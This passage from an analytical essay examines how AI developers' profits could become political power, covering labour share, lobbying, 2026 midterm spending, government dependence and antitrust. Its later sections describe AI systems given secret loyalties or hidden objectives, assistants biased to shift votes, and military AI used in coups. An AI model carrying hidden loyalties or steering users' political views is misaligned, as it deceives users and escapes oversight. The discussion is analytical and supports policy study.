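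In the example with an elasticity of 2, suppose capital at first earns 20 per cent a year before wear and obsolescence. As capital per worker grows, this return falls towards a floor of about 6.7 per cent. If investors need 10 per cent to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting, they stop adding capital when the amount per worker reaches 16 times its starting level, and capital's share of income settles at two-thirds. If machines become obsolete sooner and investors need 15 per cent, they stop at about 2.6 times the starting level, and capital's share settles at 44 per cent. The share approaches 100 per cent only if investors will accept a return of 6.7 per cent or less.

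Albrecht suggests that the most advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year. It would then have to earn 33 per cent a year, including 3 per cent to compensate investors for waiting. Fast progress therefore makes workers easier to replace but also makes each generation of machines a shorter-lived investment. Trammell and Patel can answer that robots which build robots would make new capital very cheap and productive, which would raise the floor. Albrecht is right that the answer depends on amounts, which nobody knows. But capital's share could matter well short of 100 per cent, since even two-thirds would reverse the starting division between owners and workers.

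### What has happened to jobs

Studies disagree about whether AI has begun to replace workers on a noticeable scale. Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). More than 80 per cent said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three.

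American payroll records give more cause for concern about young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no similar decline. In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), however, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, though they saw tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations.

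These results can be reconciled. If a group makes up 1 per cent of the workforce and its employment falls by 13 per cent, total employment falls by 0.13 per cent, which is too little to stand out in national figures. People who fail to get a first job may also stay in education or take other work, so they don't appear in unemployment figures. But in the same years interest rates rose and technology companies cut back after the pandemic, so the decline among young workers may not be entirely due to AI.

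The surveys and payroll records cover AI systems older than those on sale in late 2026, and employers take time to reorganise, so the data do not rule out much larger job losses later. They also do not show who keeps the money a firm saves by hiring fewer people, which matters more for the argument about AI developers.

### When headquarters knows what workers know

AI can shift control within a company even if nobody loses a job. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners could not run an economy well, because the knowledge they needed was scattered among people who could not easily pass it on. A shopkeeper, for example, knows which customers will wait for a late delivery. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens when AI can record such knowledge and send it to headquarters.

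In their model, a company's headquarters works with local managers, such as those who run cafés. As in Grossman and Hart's theory, a manager with residual control rights over a café has more reason to invest effort in it, which in this model means learning what the neighbourhood likes. If she alone can hold that knowledge, she should own the café. If AI can turn the knowledge into data that headquarters can buy and use, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge.

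With two cafés, central ownership is certain to produce more when

$$\lambda > 1+3\alpha$$

$\lambda$ measures how much coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and $\alpha$ is the part of that value she could obtain without headquarters. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, central ownership is better whenever $\lambda$ is above 1.6.

AI also lets headquarters process more information. If it has $N$ cafés but can follow only $\bar{K}$ of them, the condition becomes

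$$\lambda > \frac{N}{\bar{K}}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

If a company has 100 cafés and headquarters can follow 20 of them, $\lambda$ must be above about 6. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, $\lambda$ only has to be above about 1.2. A company could therefore centralise even if its managers' abilities and its owners' ambitions stayed the same.

Retailers have done something like this with older technology. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This is consistent with their model, but the growth came before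 modern AI, and many other things helped chains to grow.

AI can also carry knowledge in the other direction, from large firms to small ones. Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a café chain's headquarters has hard-won knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while much of the local manager's job is already written down in a manual. With good AI, an independent café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as a chain does. Goldfarb expects this to spread power if many people have access to AI and several developers compete to supply it.

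How much power AI developers gain from workers' recorded knowledge depends largely on who keeps it. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model using its nurses' notes keeps what the model has learned. But if a developer can use the notes to improve its own general model, it can sell part of what the nurses know to every other hospital. Developers' contracts with businesses commonly prohibit such use, so for now recording workers' knowledge probably gives more power to employers than to developers.

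### How displaced workers can lose twice

Developers gain directly from replacing workers when they can charge well above cost for the AI that does it. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows that displaced workers may then suffer "double harm", losing first when cheap AI arrives and again when its price rises.

The second loss is that raising the price of AI can hurt the workers it replaced, even though they compete with it. Suppose a call-centre worker earning $100 a day loses her job to AI and finds work in a care home for $80, where pay stays low because other displaced workers have moved into care work too. AI has also made some goods cheaper, so her cost of living falls by a tenth, and her $80 buys what about $89 used to buy. The developer then raises its price until her cost of living returns to its original level. Her $80 now buys only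 what $80 used to buy, but the call centre still doesn't rehire her, because AI remains cheaper than a person.

Athey and Scott Morton model an AI supplier that can charge a usage fee and an access fee. The usage fee raises the cost of each unit a business customer produces, while the access fee raises the customer's fixed costs. If each firm's other fixed costs are $10 million, an access fee of $10 million halves the number of firms the market can support, before counting any change in people's incomes. Consumers then have fewer products to choose from. If a government caps only one fee, the supplier can recover some of the lost revenue by raising the other.

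The developer can't raise its fees without limit, because at some point a firm would do better to employ people again. That point comes at a lower fee when AI has already pushed down displaced workers' pay. Lower pay therefore limits the developer's fees slightly, but this does nothing to restore the workers' wages.

Athey and Scott Morton do not find double harm in every case, since displaced workers can sometimes gain from a higher AI price if the industry that hires them needs skilled and unskilled workers in nearly fixed proportions. Their main model has a single foreign supplier whose profits leave the country. That is a fairly good fit for a country that imports its AI, but it fits the United States only if the profits go to so few people that they hardly circulate in the economy. Open-weight models and competing developers would limit the second loss by keeping AI cheap, but they would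 not prevent the first and might bring it on sooner.

### Which owners gain

A falling labour share enriches owners of capital in general, and AI developers are only one group of them. If the labour share fell by 10 percentage points in an economy with an income of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American one, owners would receive an extra $3 trillion a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, at the annual rates reported in autumn 2026, was about a twentieth of that sum, before costs. Developers' revenue would grow if AI replaced enough workers to cause such a fall, but most of the gain could still go to the employers that use AI, or to their customers.

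Some of these owners are ordinary people. A pension fund that holds shares in an insurer gains when the insurer replaces its claims staff with AI, and so do the teachers and nurses who will draw those pensions. Landlords may gain too. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine predict that landlords and energy companies will earn more than ever, while café chains and marketing firms become irrelevant.

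Trammell and Patel are less optimistic about property. An ordinary house doesn't help make robots or run data centres, and the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They estimate that owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income. They expect company shares to gain the most, but 42 per cent of Americans owned none in 2022, even through funds.

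The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to around 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

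Inequality could then keep growing, because rich people tend to save more and have access to better investments. If a rich family's wealth grows by 9 per cent a year and a poorer family's by 6 per cent, a tenfold gap becomes 23-fold in 30 years. In the past, accumulating capital slowed this process by lowering the return on capital and raising wages. Trammell and Patel think full automation would remove that correction.

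They also worry that the fastest-growing companies stay private. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent by the time they wrote. Anthropic has since listed, so small investors and pension funds can now buy its shares, but its founders and early backers made their largest gains before then. Owning shares also brings much less control than wealth. Pension funds could own most of Anthropic and still lose a general shareholder vote to its founders.

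Historically, innovators seem to have kept very little of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American businesses had captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mainly because competitors copied the innovations and prices fell.

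Nordhaus's estimate is a good reason to doubt that developers will keep most of the value of AI. But it is an average across the economy, and a developer with a long lead could do much better. If AI created $10 trillion of value a year, even 2 per cent would be $200 billion, which three developers might divide among themselves. The estimate is therefore stronger evidence against developers taking most of the economy's income than against their becoming very powerful companies.

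### Objections to Trammell and Patel

Trammell and Patel propose a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners cannot avoid it by investing elsewhere. Albrecht objects that such a tax would hurt workers for as long as firms still need them. If investors insist on earning 5 per cent after tax, then under a 50 per cent tax a machine must earn 10 per cent before anyone will build it. Firms then build fewer machines, and the remaining workers produce and earn less. International coordination would stop capital from moving abroad, but people could still spend their money instead of investing it.

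The objection is weaker if the government gives the revenue to workers, because a transfer can exceed the wages they lose. It also weakens as automation advances, because people with no wages to lose would care mostly about the transfer.

Trammell and Patel assume that people will go on owning the capital and controlling what it does, and that courts will protect their property on any scale. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little reason to expect this if AI systems are more capable than people at everything. AI systems might come to hold property themselves, and a human owner who does not understand an investment has only nominal control over it.

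Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would matter much in itself if everyone were rich and secure. He worries more that great wealth turns into power. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because Trammell and Patel also want to spread ownership of capital, not just income, so that power stays widely shared.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine explain how people who lose their wages could also lose political power. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power, through votes or revolt. Technology companies, for example, couldn't make money without programmers, so they gave them high salaries, free meals and even laundry services.

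The same reasoning applies to schools. Suppose a government spends $150,000 on a child's education and later collects an extra $10,000 a year in tax for 40 years. It receives $400,000, so even a selfish government has reason to pay for the schooling. If AI does the work the child would have done, the extra tax disappears. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government no longer has a financial reason to employ them.

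Drago and Laine compare this with the resource curse, the tendency of countries with great mineral wealth to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Many resource-rich countries are rentier states, which live mainly on income from a resource and need little tax from their citizens. A government that can pay its army and officials with oil money has less reason to educate its people or listen to them.

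Drago and Laine expect AI companies to become the "new rentiers". These companies would sell AI to every employer that wants to replace its staff, and would move into as many of those employers' industries as they could. Governments would depend on taxes from AI companies and their largest customers. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a shift from the OECD pattern to that of the oil states. Companies could lose their customers as wages disappeared, but they could still trade with one another and serve the aims of a few rich owners.

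They think this curse would be stronger than the one from oil. An oil state still needs people to run the wells, staff its offices and serve in its army, and it has to prepare for when the oil runs out. AI could do all those jobs, and it would keep improving.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave Oman's ruler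 a reason to win over his people.

Norway did far better than either. It put its oil money into a public fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

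Oil wealth therefore lets rulers neglect their people, but it does not force them to. This matters for AI because the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, already has elections, courts and a broad tax system, which many oil states never had. Drago and Laine reply that few countries are governed as well as Norway, and that governments with AI surveillance and cheap drones would have less to fear from a revolt like the one that worried Oman's ruler. Their reply is stronger for autocracies, where fear of revolt restrains rulers, than for democracies whose voters can still remove a government.

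Trammell and Patel dispute the link between work and political power. They argue that people may keep some power because they can do damage, even if nobody needs their labour. This is true, but a government that can detect and suppress threats cheaply would weaken that power too, and few people would want their rights to depend on their ability to do damage.

Technology has changed who holds power before. Drago and Laine describe how bronze weapons favoured a small warrior elite, because bronze was scarce. Iron was easier to obtain, so states could arm large parts of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. They want people to build AI tools that keep individuals economically useful, which would make AI more like iron. Cheap open-weight models might do this for a time, but only while a person using one can still do something the model can't do alone.

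In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, though he presents it as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. He argues that throughout history, owners of capital and workers have needed each other. If AI ends this dependence, elites will have reason to undo reforms such as public education. Carvalho notes that this danger does not depend on a lack of competition among AI companies. If AI were cheap and sold by a hundred developers, employers and governments could still stop needing people, and power would pass to them instead of the developers.

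### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues go further and ask whether any group of people would keep the power that workers lose. People steer the economy deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer it without trying, because businesses need their labour and want the wages they spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output. If AI replaces workers, people lose this unintended influence, and their deliberate influence weakens because they have less money and their strikes do less harm.

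No one has to plan for AI to replace workers. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Payroll taxes can add to the pressure. If a worker earns $50,000 and her employer pays another $7,500 in payroll taxes, the employer saves money by replacing her with AI that costs $55,000, even though that is more than her wages. People who expect AI to take over an occupation may also stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer skilled applicants and more reason to use AI.

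In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people remain comfortable on income from investments or the state while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the worse one, businesses that run on AI outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities. National output could be growing quickly in both cases, so the usual economic figures would be of little use as a warning.

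Redistribution would reduce poverty but could make people more dependent. A government that taxes wages needs its citizens to work and cooperate. If it instead taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, citizens need the government more than it needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think that redistribution would make people rely more on democratic institutions just as AI was weakening those institutions.

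Their argument depends on AI becoming better than people at almost everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this and similar scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI progress stalled while employers still needed people for important work, those people would keep much of their bargaining power and might even be paid more.

Gradual disempowerment also complicates the claim that developers will gather power. A developer under competitive pressure would have to hand its own decisions to AI, just as its customers would. Its owners might then hold immense wealth on paper without being able to understand or direct what their company did. They would have gained power over other people for a while, then lost it to AI systems that nobody controlled.

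## How economic weight turns into political power

Wealth gives a developer political power only if it changes what officials or voters do. It might do so through lobbying and campaign money, governments' need for the developer's services and taxes, or the developer's control over what people read and hear.

### Lobbying

Ordinary profit-seeking is enough to explain lobbying. Suppose a bill would cost a developer $2 billion, and $5 million of lobbying lowers the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point. The lobbying saves the developer $20 million on average, four times its cost. The public may lose more than the developer gains, but if the loss is only $10 a person, hardly anyone will give up a day to fight for the bill. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes organise more easily than large groups with small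 ones.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled.

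These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying spending over six months was about 0.03 per cent of its revenue for the second quarter alone. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), by the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder, examined why companies spend so little when government decisions are worth so much to them. It found little evidence that campaign contributions changed legislators' votes, so companies may spend little because the money gains them little influence.

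Money seems to buy access. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet the attendees when the group said they were donors. Access may matter more for AI than for other subjects because few officials understand the systems well enough to do without the companies' advice.

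In September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, reports that they promised four layers of internal controls and independent audits, and left open the possibility that these promises would become law. Sensible rules can still favour the companies that help to write them. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $65 billion would spend about 0.03 per cent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40 per cent. Lawmakers could avoid much of this disadvantage to smaller companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models or the largest companies.

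The industry's record on legislation is mixed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had lobbied for the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies that fail to persuade Congress may still get some of what they want from a friendly president, though an executive order is easier to reverse than a statute.

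### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies' executives and investors also funded super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

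AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports more than $180 million, but this counts donations, including to groups that don't disclose their donors, and the committees had not spent all of it. Outside groups of every kind spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026). The $79 million from AI super PACs is about 2 per cent of that.

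The two networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Alex Bores had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his side. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future had removed a prominent opponent without gaining an ally.

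The table covers close November races in which AI groups spent money, either then or in the primaries. It draws on White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, except for the higher South Carolina figure, which is Stan's.

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
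| Michigan Senate | just over $1 million for Mike Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |
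| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall | Marshall lost |

The AI groups' side lost seven of these nine races. However, Democrats did well across the country, so the Republicans among these candidates might have lost by more without the money.

A high success rate can be just as misleading. A committee that backs 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning and ten with a 50 per cent chance can expect 43 winners out of 50 even if its spending changes no votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows a similar pattern in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that the AI networks took as their model. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

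AI groups also came to prefer safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Money spent on a candidate who is sure to win can't affect the result, but it may earn the candidate's goodwill.

A super PAC can also influence legislators it never spends money on. If a senator thinks that voting for a strict AI law carries a 20 per cent risk of a $10 million campaign against her, she may vote no, and the super PAC's influence won't appear in campaign spending records. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and in July 2025 Congress passed a law on digital currencies that the industry wanted. Many Republicans already supported it, so the money may have made little difference. White argues that the industry's leverage depends on legislators' fear, and that its defeats in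 2026 have given them much less reason to fear it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### When governments need a developer

A government that runs its tax offices, hospitals or army on one developer's AI can't easily overrule that developer. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls such services could use them to dictate terms and resist regulation. This dependence can develop without anyone planning it, when an agency buys AI because it is cheaper than clerks and the developer sells it to make a profit.

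Suppose the AI saves the agency $400 million a year. Replacing the developer would take two years, during which the agency would lose those savings and spend another $200 million on temporary staff. Losing the developer would therefore cost the agency $1 billion. An official considering a strict rule has to take that cost into account even if the developer never threatens to leave.

Elon Musk's commercial satellite internet service, Starlink, has already given him a say in a war. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate Starlink near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He had this power because of SpaceX's ordinary business, though profit doesn't explain how he used it. A government can reduce this kind of dependence by agreeing in a contract when the service must be provided and by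 keeping a second supplier.

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and weapons, which Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot", shows that the state has leverage too, because it is a large customer. The department also had less to lose from the dispute because several capable developers were available. Competition between developers therefore protects governments as well as ordinary customers.

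A government could also come to depend on a developer's taxes. Suppose a developer makes $200 billion of profit a year in a country that taxes it at 25 per cent, and threatens to move half of that profit abroad unless the rate falls to 15 per cent. Giving in would cost the government $20 billion a year and refusing would cost it $25 billion, so it gives in. The developer could make this threat simply because it wants to pay less tax, without any political ambition.

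Governments have good defences against such a threat, though. If every other country charged at least 20 per cent, moving would save the developer little. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 per cent because the companies can't take the oil fields with them. Data centres are also hard to move once built, and a government can tax AI where customers use it. This dependence is also mostly in the future, since Anthropic was still making an operating loss in late 2026.

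### What people read and hear

A developer whose systems answer millions of political questions could influence elections without giving money to anyone. 80,000 Hours suggests that AI advisers might favour their developer because the company trained them to, or because nobody checked what they had learned in training.

AI can change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that increased persuasion also tended to make its statements less accurate. Participants knew they were in a study, so the effects might be smaller in ordinary use.

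A small bias in an AI assistant's answers could change the result of a close vote. If 10 million voters ask the assistant about a proposed tax on AI, and its answers persuade 1 per cent of them to switch from yes to no, the margin changes by 200,000 votes. No single user would notice the bias, and outsiders would have to compare thousands of answers to find it. Rival developers' biases might cancel out on many issues, but all developers would gain from defeating a tax on AI.

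Profit gives a developer a motive for such bias but also a reason to avoid it, because people may abandon an assistant they don't trust. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. The episode showed how easily someone inside a company can alter what a very large audience reads. A subtler change could have lasted much longer. There is no evidence that a developer has deliberately used its assistant to win a vote on regulation.

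### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A company might also become so rich that governments could no longer restrain it. Suppose a developer produces 1 per cent of the world's output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3 per cent. It reaches half of world output when

$$0.01\times1.3^{t}=0.99\times1.03^{t},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{\ln 99}{\ln(1.3/1.03)}\approx 19.7\text{ years}$$

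Its share would be only about 9 per cent after ten years, but would reach 92 per cent after thirty.

No company yet has the share of world output assumed at the starting point. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, equal to about 0.6 per cent of world output, and Anthropic's annualised revenue in October 2026 was equal to about 0.07 per cent. These figures overstate the companies' shares of output, because revenue includes the value of what they buy from suppliers.

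The result depends on fast growth lasting two decades. If the developer grew by 30 per cent a year for ten years and then by 5 per cent, it would need another 118 years to reach half. It would either run short of chips, electricity and land, which other people own, or have to pay those owners so much that they grew rich as well.

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar gives four conditions for a company or country to outgrow the world. One is that it must already account for more than half of world output. A developer with 1 per cent is very far from that, and while the rest of the world has the larger economy, its countries and companies can trade with each other and pay for competing AI.

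The leader would also have to accept lower output in the short run by giving up some of its trade, which conflicts with ordinary profit-seeking. A developer that sells AI to everyone helps its customers grow. If the rest of the world grew by 15 per cent a year because of that AI, the developer would need about 37 years, instead of 20, to reach half of world output. The developer could preserve its lead by refusing to sell, but it would lose the revenue that pays for its growth, so a company seeking only profit will usually sell.

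Another of Hadshar's conditions is that the leader must stop its technology from spreading. Open-weight models have trailed the frontier by only a few months, so developers are not currently doing this. The last condition is that the leader must not worry that a group inside it will do the same. If a country outgrew the world, a faction that controlled more than half of the country's resources could then outgrow everyone else in it, so the others have a reason to oppose the plan from the start.

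Taxes would slow the process less than one might expect. A developer that paid a quarter of its profit in tax and reinvested the rest would grow by 22.5 per cent a year instead of 30, and would reach half of world output after about 26 years. But the government could use the revenue to build its own AI or support competitors. Laws that broke up the company would have a more direct effect.

Hadshar considers all of this quite speculative, and outgrowing the world seems the least likely way for a developer to turn profit into power. A developer could have great influence over its own government long before it owned half the world's output.

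### Whether wealth can rule without force

A company's wealth consists largely of legal claims that it depends on courts and police to enforce. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese finance company Ant Group, publicly criticised financial regulators. Days later, the authorities stopped Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Democracies must follow slower procedures, but they too can tax a company, fine it or take away its licences. On this view, developers' wealth can't give them lasting rule unless someone also takes control of the state or its weapons.

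Companies have occasionally had their own armies. The English East India Company began as a trading business in 1600 and had more than 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century. It ruled much of India, partly to protect and increase its profits. A profit-seeking company can therefore come to rule millions of people, though this one did so by conquest. It also needed a legal charter from Britain, and the more powerful British state took over its territories in 1858.

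*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how someone might gain control of a modern state. People who plan coups have always needed others to obey them, or at least to stay out of the way. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. AI could replace some of the people whose refusal would otherwise make a coup fail.

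Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to cooperate, and each has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only three people have to cooperate, the chance rises to about 73 per cent.

80,000 Hours describes several ways to gain control of military AI. A government might train its systems to obey the head of state even when an order is illegal. Someone at an AI developer might give the systems a secret loyalty, which those systems could pass on when they help build later ones. An attacker with much better AI might hack into many military systems at once. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, though so far these have been basic and easy to detect.

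Someone has to decide to create a secret loyalty or order an army to arrest the legislature. Neither results from setting prices to maximise profit. If extreme concentration of power requires a coup, then its last step requires malicious intent, even if the earlier steps do not.

Profit-seeking can make a coup easier. A defence ministry prefers equipment that follows orders, so a developer that wants the contract has a reason to supply it. If the market has only one or two suppliers, a plotter has fewer companies to infiltrate or win over. A later president or chief executive may use the systems for a coup, even if the developer wanted only to win the contract.

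Replacing staff with AI would also remove a check on company leaders. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of government and company leaders have always needed a coalition of senior people who could turn against them. OpenAI's staff showed how strong such a coalition can be in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to leave unless Sam Altman returned. Staff could make the same threat against a chief executive who was abusing power, but it would be much weaker if AI did most of their work.

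The risk of a coup depends on both the leaders' intentions and the structure they inherit. Better-intentioned leaders would reduce the risk while they stayed in office. Dividing control of military AI among several suppliers and officials would also protect against later leaders.

### Resistance that has worked

Voters have stopped AI projects even when the companies had far more money. Stan reports that on 3 November 2026 they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Olson's theory helps to explain this. People who live near a proposed data centre expect it to affect their electricity bills, water and surroundings, so they are a small group with a large stake, as companies usually are when they lobby Congress. The developer also needs local permission to build.

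Anger about data centres also affected national politics. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that the anger helped Democrats in important races as they won control of Congress. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated the candidate she had called "Data Center Darline". But rich people did not lose everywhere. Gioino (2026), in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics*, notes that California's proposed wealth tax was behind in the count the day after the election.

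Local votes against data centres limit construction more than they limit AI developers' power. A company that loses a vote in one town can try another town or another country. If enough places refuse, computing capacity becomes scarcer and more expensive. This benefits companies that already own data centres and makes it harder for newcomers to enter, so residents may succeed in blocking construction and still leave the industry more concentrated.

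Public opposition may also explain part of the rise in lobbying. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that companies were spending historic amounts because Americans were demanding accountability and regulation. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half aimed at reducing harm. Companies would have less reason to spend so much if they expected to get their way without it.

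### When the state takes control

A government could stop developers from becoming too powerful by taking over the most advanced AI, but this might replace several centres of power with one. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials. In its fictional scenario, the American government merges all AI development into a secret project because it fears China. A council of officials and company executives then controls the best systems, and hardly anyone outside the council can check what it does.

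The United States created a similar monopoly after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government ownership of the material for nuclear weapons and reactors, and put a civilian commission in charge. Congress set up its own committee to oversee the work, so no single official had full control. Control of AI would be harder to divide in this way, because the same system can advise the president, monitor citizens and direct weapons.

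Governments can also supervise developers without owning them. 80,000 Hours suggests giving Congress and independent auditors access to the most capable models when a public release would be unsafe, and writing contracts that stop either the developer or the government from gaining too much control. Voters can remove elected officials but not company executives. But officials also command the police and the army, so keeping developers outside the state preserves a useful check. Anthropic could refuse the Defense Department's demands only because it was a separate company. If the department had owned Anthropic, it could have ordered the staff to remove the ban on surveillance.

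## What competition law can do about concentration without wrongdoing

Competition law, known in America as antitrust, is the usual way for governments to limit a company's power without taking the company over. But under American law a monopoly is illegal only if the company won or kept it through conduct that excludes rivals. A developer that dominated the market by building better models would have done nothing illegal, however powerful it became.

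### Lawful monopolies

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits monopolisation. In 1945 Judge Learned Hand applied it to Alcoa, which made about 90 per cent of the new aluminium ingot sold in America. Hand accepted that a company might have a monopoly "thrust upon it", for example if the market had room for only one efficient plant. High training costs could put an AI developer in that position.

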